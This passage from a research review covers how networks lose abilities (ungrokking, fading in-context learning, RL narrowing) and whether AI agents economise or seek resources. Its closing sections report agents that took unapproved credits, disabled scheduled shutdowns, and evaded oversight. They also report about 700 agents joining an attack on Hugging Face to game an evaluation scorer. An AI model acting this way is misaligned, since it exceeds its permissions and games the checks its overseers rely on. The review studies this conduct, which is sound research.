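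Varma and colleagues predicted that the switch would also work in reverse. They trained networks on the full set of sums until they had learned the general method, then continued training them on a much smaller set of those sums. When the smaller set was large enough, the networks still got nearly all the other sums right. Below a certain size, their accuracy on those other sums fell to almost zero, and this size was the same whatever the strength of the penalty. Networks trained on many other tasks behaved the same way.

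This reversal, called ungrokking, is a clear case of shedding. The network had a real ability, and its total of error and penalty is lower without it, since unfamiliar sums no longer affect its training. The loss leaves anyone who wanted a network that can add worse off. Getting the ability back would be slow unless the developers restored the missing examples, because the time a network takes to grok rises faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks.

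The theory has gaps. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 possible sums, slightly above their estimate of the threshold. At least six ended up with a mixture of the two methods, and one of these got 83% of new sums right. Networks can also grok without any weight penalty, though more slowly. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself is somewhat biased toward efficient circuits.

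### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability can appear during training and then disappear.

In one experiment, researchers showed 12-layer transformers eight images of handwritten characters with their labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so a network could find a match and copy its label. But each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so a network could instead store the labels in its weights. To find out which it was doing, the researchers gave it prompts that randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters. Memorised labels don't help on this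 test, and guessing is right 50% of the time. In a second test, the prompt contained no match for the ninth image, so only memorised labels could help.

Accuracy on the first test rose to a peak and then declined until the ability was gone, while accuracy on the second rose slowly. The training error fell throughout, so a developer watching only that figure would have noticed nothing wrong. An earlier study with the same settings did not show the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

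Making the network deeper didn't help. Wider networks lost the ability more slowly, as did networks that had to learn 12,800 characters. Making some characters much more common than others, as some words are in ordinary language, delayed both the peak and the decline, but an extreme imbalance prevented in-context learning from appearing. A moderate weight penalty was the most reliable remedy and stopped the decline for as long as the experiments lasted.

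The burden of maintaining the ability therefore can't explain its loss. The ability faded when training did not penalize large weights, and adding a penalty preserved it, apparently because copying a label from the prompt takes smaller weights than storing thousands of labels. A penalty can protect an ability by falling more heavily on the alternative. In line with this, penalizing the layers that probably store the labels slowed the decline, whereas penalizing only the attention layers did not.

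In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined a two-layer network to find out why in-context learning appears at all if it doesn't last. The network ended up with a hybrid strategy that uses memorised labels, but only to choose among the labels in the prompt. When the prompt contained the right label next to the wrong image, the network chose correctly between the prompt's two labels 98.7% of the time. It almost never produced the right label when the prompt didn't contain it.

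Both strategies use the network's second layer to copy a label from the prompt into the answer, but they need the first layer to do different things. Sharing the second layer makes in-context learning easier to acquire. When the researchers trained a network from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve, it made little progress for a long time. When they started it with the trained second layer of a network that had already lost the ability, it learned quickly. A network that has lost in-context learning may therefore be able to relearn it quickly if the training data require it, because it still has the second layer it needs. This may depend on how the network was trained, since a second layer from a network trained for long on data that allowed only the hybrid strategy did not help.

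A small mathematical model captures the contest. Let $L_1$ be the error of in-context learning, $L_2$ the error of the hybrid strategy, and $C$ a term that is large when both are strong. Training minimises

$$(L_1 + \mu)\,L_2 + \alpha C,$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the competition and $\mu$ is a handicap on in-context learning. If $\mu$ is above zero, only the hybrid strategy can bring the product down to zero, so it wins in the end even though it develops more slowly. If $\mu$ is zero, either strategy can do so, and the faster one stays. In the experiments, the handicap probably came from having to match two different drawings of the same character. When the researchers put an exact copy of the ninth image in the prompt, in-context learning lasted, both in the two-layer network and in a 12-layer one.

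### Predicting the switch

If a network changes strategy because another one has become better for it, the timing of the change should be predictable. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues tested this on three kinds of task in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). In the simplest, a network is trained on balls drawn from a set of urns, and it predicts the next ball from the earlier draws. The memorising strategy is to predict as if the urn were one of the training urns, while the general strategy is to predict as if it could hold any mixture of balls. Memorising gives better predictions for the training urns and worse ones for new urns. With an intermediate number of training urns, networks first used the general strategy and later switched to memorising.

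Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a weighing of evidence. After $N$ steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

$$\eta(N,D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - \Delta K(D)^{\beta}.$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much better memorising predicts the training data, and $\Delta K^{\beta}$ is how much more complex it is, which they estimate by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ come from fitting the formula to the networks' behaviour. The switch happens when the two terms are equal, at

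$$N^* = \left(\frac{\Delta K(D)^{\beta}}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

If $\alpha$ were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would make the general strategy last four times as long. Adding urns makes memorising more complex. With enough urns, the two strategies give nearly the same predictions, so $\Delta L$ approaches zero and the network may never switch. With only three fitted constants, the formula explained 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions on a task of fitting straight-line relationships. It did about as well on the urn task and slightly less well on a classification task.

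The account is "rational" in a limited sense. An ideal reasoner with the same preference for simplicity would switch at about the same time, but the theory assumes that preference without explaining it. The complexity penalty also differs from upkeep because the second term doesn't grow with $N$. It works like a one-time penalty for adopting the memorising strategy, and it matters less as evidence accumulates. The network gives up its general strategy because a more complex one predicts the training data better, even though the switch saves nothing.

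This also explains why grokking goes the other way, from memorising to a general method. Both methods of addition get the training examples right, so the network ends up with the simpler one, which is the general method when there are enough examples. With the urns, memorising is more accurate on the training data, and if training runs long enough, that accuracy outweighs the simplicity of the general method.

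### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers often train it further by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This clearly raises accuracy on a single try, but researchers disagree about how it affects the model's ability to solve problems it used to solve only occasionally.

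They measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. It gets 5% right on average with one try each, but almost certainly solves all ten within 256 tries. If training raises the success rate to 90% on six of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other four, the model averages 54% with one try each but never solves more than six.

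In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with few tries, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 tries than its trained version. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, since the researchers checked the base model's correct answers to 25 problems that it rarely solved and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that this kind of training mostly helps a model find solutions it could already produce, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new ones.

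Other experiments contradict the stronger claim that a trained model can't solve problems its base model can't. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with four billion weights on a family of puzzles about programming a robot-sorting factory. Before training, the model couldn't solve any of them in 128 tries. Ordinary training failed because a model that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. They therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. It then improved suddenly and eventually solved all of them. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a model that works with images similarly learned to solve some mazes of a complexity at which its base model had failed in all 512 tries.

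Some of these gains may come from making old skills more reliable, as *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues. A solution that takes twenty steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works about once in a million tries. If training raises each step to 90%, it works about once in eight. This is a real new ability, even though the model could already do each step some of the time. Skills that the model lacks entirely are harder to add this way. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising basic skills helped little with tasks that also required an unfamiliar one.

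A model can gain and lose abilities in the same training run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed a model with seven billion weights and found that it learned to solve some problems its base model had failed in all 256 tries, but lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. They attribute the losses to too much practice on problems the model can already solve. A model that succeeds in one of eight tries will almost certainly succeed at least once in 256, so more practice on that problem can't extend the range of what it solves, but still concentrates the model on the solutions it already produces most often. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, accuracy on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try, while the share of problems solved at least once in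 256 tries fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight tries, it solved more problems within 256 tries than the base model did.

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) asked whether a model forgets the missing solutions or just stops trying them. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, because a computer can list every solution. The table tracks one three-billion-weight model through training.

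| Stage of training | Solved in one try | Solved in 256 tries | Share of all solutions found in 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.1% | 22.8% | 9.7% |
| Step 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% | 33.7% |
| Step 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% | 15.2% |
| Step 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% | 11.1% |

The model found only a third as many solutions at step 275 as at step 50. But when Zhou and Li gave it the first number and operation of a neglected kind of solution, it completed that kind 21.2% of the time, up from 1.8% without help. Earlier in training, the same help had raised the rate to only 11.3%. So the model had become better at carrying out these solutions even though it started them less often. Mixing some of the weights from step 50 back into the late model increased the share of solutions it found by 37% without lowering its accuracy on a single try.

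The table also shows why the choice of baseline matters. The model had narrowed sharply since step 50, but it solved more problems than the base model even over 256 tries, partly because the base model rarely wrote its answers in a valid format.

This narrowing can happen without a weight penalty. A model's probabilities for its next word must add up to one, so making one opening more likely makes others less likely. Giving up rare solutions is worthwhile for a user who wants one good answer, but not for someone who can run hundreds of attempts and check them all. The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' finding that standard training often narrows a model's range, but not their view that the base model limits what the trained model can solve.

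### Losses that gain nothing

In catastrophic forgetting, a network loses an old skill while learning a new one, although both are still needed. Suppose a network has two weights, both starting at zero. Its first task requires $w_1 = 1$, so training sets the weights to $(1, 0)$. Its second task requires $w_1 + w_2 = 3$. Gradient descent on the second task alone raises both weights equally and stops at $(2, 1)$, which no longer meets the first requirement. The weights $(1, 2)$ would have met both requirements with the same squared norm, 5, so losing the first skill did not make the weights any smaller.

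Varma and colleagues describe ungrokking as a special case of catastrophic forgetting, since in both the network loses an ability that its current training examples don't test. But in ungrokking, developers only remove examples, and the network gets a smaller penalty in return for the lost ability. Catastrophic forgetting usually happens when training on new examples accidentally overwrites old skills. Only ungrokking is evidence that having less of an ability can be better by the measure the network is trained to optimize.

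Loss of plasticity is a different failure, in which a network trained for a long time on changing tasks becomes worse at learning anything new. One possible cause is that some units come to output zero for every input, so training can no longer adjust them. A network that will face more tasks needs the ability to learn above all, and losing that ability doesn't make it better at its present task.

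### From small networks to large ones

The experiments on grokking and fading used small networks and artificial tasks in which two strategies competed. A large language model needs many circuits at once, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic. Varma and colleagues expect these circuits to differ widely in efficiency and in how fast they develop, so change in a large model may be gradual, unlike the sudden switches seen in modular addition.

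Several features of language models should protect in-context learning. Their training text contains a huge variety of tasks and many rare words, both of which delayed fading in the small networks, and developers often use weight decay. Singh and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the variety of language may be why nobody had yet documented the loss in large models. They found fading when they replaced the images with word representations from real language models, but the task was still to match examples with labels. Larger size could also make the loss more likely, because Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks had a weaker preference for simplicity and memorised more. A developer who trains a model for unusually long on narrow data therefore has reason to test in-context learning directly.

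The narrowing under reinforcement learning needs less extrapolation, because researchers observed it in working language models with up to 32 billion weights. Zhou and Li found that models with 7 and 14 billion weights also varied their first calculations less on ordinary mathematics problems, but on long problems they also had more trouble completing neglected solutions. The effect depends on how developers train the models. One series of models, which learned from worked examples and from comparisons between answers before reinforcement learning, became more accurate and kept the variety of its first steps.

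## AI agents that choose how much to compute, and agents that seek more

In the experiments on neural networks so far, a designer or the training process took abilities away. An AI agent built on such a network can sometimes decide for itself to compute less, rewrite its own software or take resources that nobody gave it. Bostrom and Omohundro had such agents in mind when they wrote about instrumental convergence, so the agents' behaviour bears more directly on that idea than the behaviour of shrews or accounting firms does.

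### Charging an agent for each decision

Most game-playing agents use a constant amount of computation because their designers fix it in advance and the agents never learn how much they use. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces Compute DQN, an agent that gets this information and can control how much computation it uses. It is based on Deep Q-Network (DQN), a standard program that learns Atari video games by trial and error. The games run at 60 frames a second and DQN picks a move every five frames, so it makes 12 decisions a second. Compute DQN also chooses whether to repeat each move for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames, so it can slow down to 1.5 decisions a second.

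The agent's reward at each step is

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} - c_t,$$

where $r_t^{\text{task}}$ is what it earns in the game, and $c_t$ is a fixed price $c$ if it has just made a decision and zero while it repeats a move. Some agents would face such a price naturally. Orenstein and colleagues imagine a controller that turns a solar panel to follow the sun and runs on the panel's own electricity, so that every calculation leaves less power to export.

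Atari games do not specify how much reward to deduct for each decision, so the researchers set this deduction, $c$, for each game to the average reward that a fully trained DQN agent earned per decision. The standard DQN agent's deductions therefore exactly cancel its reward. An agent that made 30% as many decisions and earned 80% as much reward would keep half of what the standard agent earns before deductions.

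Across 46 games, Compute DQN averaged 3.6 decisions a second instead of 12. It scored higher than DQN on 75% of the games and averaged 233% of a human player's score, compared with DQN's 189%. Its worst result was in *Demon Attack*, where it scored 30% below DQN.

The saving in computation is a firmer result than the gain in score. The agents had been given a reason to save computation, not to play better, and their higher scores have other possible sources. Both kinds of agent trained for 40 million decisions, but an agent that decides less often sees more of the game per decision. DQN saw 200 million frames per game, while Compute DQN saw between 262 million and 1,341 million. When Orenstein and colleagues trained DQN at a fixed four decisions a second, Compute DQN beat it on only 61% of 44 games, so part of the improvement came from the slower pace. With Rainbow, a stronger learning program,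 agents that could choose their pace made about two decisions a second and scored higher on 57% of games.

The agents also saved computation when frequent decisions were less useful. In *Pong*, the agent decided more often as the ball approached its paddle and less often once it had hit the ball back. In *Breakout*, the agent halved its decision rate early in training, when it still played too badly for frequent decisions to be worth the computation, and raised the rate again after it had learned to play well.

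The researchers trained agents on three games, with computation penalties ranging from a tenth of the usual level to ten times that level. The agents made fewer decisions per second as the penalty rose and approached 12 per second as it neared zero, so there is no evidence that they would save computation without a penalty. High penalties also lowered scores in *Breakout* and *Asterix*, while *Pong* agents played well even at very low decision rates. At ten times the usual level, the penalty for even the slowest possible play is 1.25 times the standard agent's total reward over the same period, so a lower score there isn't necessarily a mistake.

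These agents used less computation but kept the ability to use more. Compute DQN speeds up in *Breakout* when the ball does, and it keeps its whole network in memory however rarely it uses it, so it saves computation but not memory. Orenstein and colleagues didn't test whether an agent that had long played slowly under a high computation penalty would speed up again if the penalty were reduced. It might need time to relearn, since training can weaken abilities that a network doesn't use.

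### Thinking less about easy questions

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and every token uses computation. According to *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), models trained by reinforcement learning reason at length about simple questions and stop too early on harder ones.

A common remedy is to penalise length during training. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives the usual form, in which a correct answer of $\ell$ tokens earns $1-\gamma\ell$ and a wrong answer earns nothing. If $p(\ell)$ is the chance that an answer of that length is correct, the expected reward is

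$$p(\ell)\,(1-\gamma\ell).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.0001 and a model can answer in 1,000 or 4,000 tokens. On an easy question, where the longer answer raises its chance of success from 90% to 95%, the expected reward falls from 0.81 to 0.57, so training favours the short answer. On a harder question, where the chance rises from 10% to 50%, the expected reward rises from 0.09 to 0.30. This follows the theory of costly computation, except that the developer sets the penalty. In practice, adding the penalty alone often makes models less accurate, which *Think Dense, Not Long* attributes partly to a mismatch between the penalty and the difficulty of the question.

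*To Think or Not to Think* found that reasoning length affects accuracy mainly on questions a model sometimes solves. Its method uses the model's own attempts at each question to estimate whether longer or shorter reasoning would help. Models trained this way wrote 37% less and became up to 4% more accurate. As with the simpler penalty, the reduction came from the reward used in training.

*Learning When to Think* (Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet, 2026) describes a model that uses the first token of its response to choose whether to answer at once, reason briefly or reason at length. After training, a model with 1.5 billion weights cut its average response on a mathematics test from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%. On an easier test it used 76% fewer tokens. The model was more accurate in the two shorter modes than in the long one, which indicates that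 it was using them for easier problems. The model makes the choice for each problem, but it learned how to choose from a training process that its developers designed.

Sometimes a separate program makes the choice. *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) distinguishes models that pick their own mode from systems in which a trained router sends each question to a model that reasons or to one that doesn't. Other routers choose between a cheaper and a more expensive model. A developer can also try the cheap model first and pass on only its failures, much as workers in Garicano's theory take rare problems to a manager. If the small model costs $s$ per question, the large one costs $L$, and the small one fails on a share $f$ of questions, this arrangement is cheaper when

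$$s + fL < L.$$

With $s = 1$, $L = 10$ and $f = 0.2$, the average compute falls from 10 to 3. But the system needs a way to recognise the small model's failures, and the developer has to keep the large model available. Distillation is one way to make the small model.

### An agent that reads too much

Agents that edit software can waste effort on reading as well as reasoning. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, describe asking an agent to replace one icon on a personal website with another already in the project. The agent had worked on the site many times, but could still spend several minutes rereading the site's files before changing two lines.

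They compared ways of working on 121 simulated editing tasks. The resource use shown in the table combines time, tokens, tool calls and the number of files read in full.

| Way of working | Tasks solved | Files read in full | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 8.5 | 122.9 |
| Search, edit and test in a fixed order | 67% | 0 | 17.2 |
| Search, then read whatever seems connected | 100% | 2.0 | 22.1 |
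| Estimate the task's size, and look further only if the edit fails | 100% | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| Cheapest successful route | 100% | | 11.7 |

Estimating first cut costs by 85% compared with reading everything. That comparison overstates the benefit, because Yin and Feng designed the read-everything policy as an extreme case and don't suggest that real agents read every file. Compared with the adaptive policy in the third row, estimating first cut costs by 16%, with the saving coming from the simpler tasks. The adaptive policy cost less on the hardest tasks, because an agent that started with too low an estimate had to try again.

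No agent chose to economise here, because Yin and Feng wrote the rule that estimates a task's size from its wording and, if necessary, one quick search. In a smaller test in which OpenAI's model GPT-4o edited a real software library, there was less unnecessary reading, and their rule again used the least effort. Yin and Feng also cite Ares, a system that picks a level of reasoning for each step of a task and uses up to 52.7% fewer reasoning tokens with similar success.

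The saving depended on keeping the ability to do more. When Yin and Feng removed the option of looking further after a failed edit, the average cost fell from 18.6 to 14.9, but the share of tasks solved fell from 100% to 85% because some tasks were harder than they looked. An agent can risk an optimistic estimate if it can correct it later, but it loses that ability if it gives up its more thorough methods.

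### Agents that rewrite their own software

A coding agent usually consists of a language model and the software around it, which includes its instructions, tools, memory and control logic. Since this software is code, the agent can edit it. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) counts such an edit as self-evolution only if it persists and changes how the agent handles later tasks.

In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a language model reads an agent's code and the log of a task the agent failed and proposes an improvement, which the agent then makes to itself. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) lets an agent learn from several of its own attempts, or from another agent's attempt at the same task, and stores the successive versions in a family tree. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "hyperagents", which can also edit the procedure that produces their improvements.

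No case has come to light of such an agent removing its own tools, code or memory because they were no longer worth keeping, though one may exist among the many edits these systems make. The lack of a known case tells us little about what agents prefer, because designers ask them for other things. The instructions in *Darwin Godel Machine*, for example, are to make a change that would improve the agent's coding ability. If designers judge the result only by how many tasks the agent solves, it has no reason to delete an unused tool unless the tool gets in its way. If the system stores earlier versions, the agent could delete a tool with little risk, since the tool would be easy to recover. To find out whether agents shed capabilities, designers would have to penalize the use of storage or the length of the agent's instructions, as Orenstein and colleagues penalized decisions.

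An agent can also make itself less capable by mistake. In the earlier example based on the theorem by Tětek and colleagues, an agent that chose slightly imperfectly could lose everything within about 67 steps. If the agent were more patient, with a discount factor of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same decline would take more than 900 steps. Slightly wrong goals do much less harm. If the agent in the example chose perfectly but its goals were off by 0.01, it would lose at most 2% of the value it could gain, however long it had been able to modify itself.

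The theorem assumes that the agent can modify itself without limit and that no human corrects it. Present systems are safer in this respect if developers test each version and can return to an earlier one. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) examines whether agents could decide which changes to keep without testing the new versions on tasks. Skipping these tests would save computation but make the outcome depend more on the agent's own judgement, and Tětek and colleagues found that small errors in that judgement can do the most damage.

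### Tests of whether agents take more

The strongest experiment on why agents seek resources is in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026). Ten language models were given seven kinds of office task on simulated computers. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut that was usually forbidden. In one task, a cloud service is about to run out of budget. The agent can reduce its use and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without approval. Other shortcuts involved using an account with higher priority or disabling a scheduled shutdown.

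The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The circumstances varied between versions of the experiment, each with 210 runs.

| Version of the task | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
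| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless for the task | 1 |

The agents almost never took resources or access when they were allowed to, though an agent that wanted these for their own sake should have taken them whether or not the task needed them. They took forbidden shortcuts mainly when they couldn't finish the task otherwise, and in 74 of the 83 clearest cases they had tried the official route first. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. However, the blocked version also gave agents the means to get around the block, so its effect may depend on how easy the shortcut was to find.

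In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for a wider range of behaviour. They had seven models administer a Linux computer and counted a model as power-seeking if it acquired resources, avoided oversight or resisted being stopped beyond what its task required. A language model reviewed 2,800 tasks and flagged 51, and human reviewers agreed with 40 of those flags, or 1.4% of all tasks. After correction, the rates for individual models ranged from zero to 5.6%.

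Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, though part of it probably reflects confusion. The model could see a list of upcoming tasks and sometimes started the next one without instructions, guessing what to do from the task's name. Across all models, the reviewing model flagged 1.0% of tasks that took up to five turns and 8.7% of those that took 16 to 20, which fits the finding that agents seek more when they are stuck. Grok 4 Fast, which gave up on hard tasks after a few turns, had a rate of zero. These rates could be too low, because humans checked only a sample of the tasks that the reviewing model had not flagged, and that model ignored unnecessary use of administrator rights where that was standard practice.

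Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested 16 successive versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think on 76 prompts about topics such as avoiding shutdown and copying itself. The share of answers with power-seeking or deceptive reasoning was 25% before reinforcement learning and preference training, reached 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. In this study, then, more training to succeed at tasks did not consistently produce more power-seeking. But the test measured what the model wrote, not what it did, and the two models that judged the answers agreed on only 55% of them at the peak.

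### Capability as such, or what the task needed

Agents outside these tests have gone much further. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 700 agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports less serious cases, in which its Claude models worked around restrictions on websites and data, with minimal effects.

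In most of these investigations and tests, the agents wanted access because it would help with a task. Many of the agents in the OpenAI evaluation had tasks that were accidentally impossible, which resembles the blocked route in *Instrumental Choices* on a far larger scale. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) draws the same conclusion about why agents wanted access from earlier incidents at both companies. In one of them, a model stopped its attack when it realised that the system it had entered was unrelated to its exercise. An agent that valued access for its own sake would have had a reason to stay. In a smaller case, *RSIGym* (2026) reports that a research agent used about six cents' worth of other models outside its budget before the researchers stopped it. The agent had only been trying out the access, so its purpose is harder to tell.

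Seeking only what the task needs is consistent with instrumental convergence, which treats resources and capability as means. The OpenAI incident looks like a small example of such convergence. Agents with many different tasks all pursued a way to fool the scorer because it would have helped every one of them. Some risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, so they weren't only trying to raise their own scores. The evidence doesn't support the stronger idea that agents collect capability whenever they can, since in the controlled tests they nearly always passed up capability they had no use for.

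How many resources an agent can use depends partly on how long its goal lasts. The tasks in *Instrumental Choices* were short, and an agent that will soon finish gains little from spare credits or a better account. The goals in *SysAdmin* lasted slightly longer, because each agent did ten tasks in a row on the same computer and could have prepared for the later ones. But ten tasks may be too few to make early preparation worthwhile. Azarm and colleagues suggest running agents for days or weeks, which would give them time to benefit from any control they gained.
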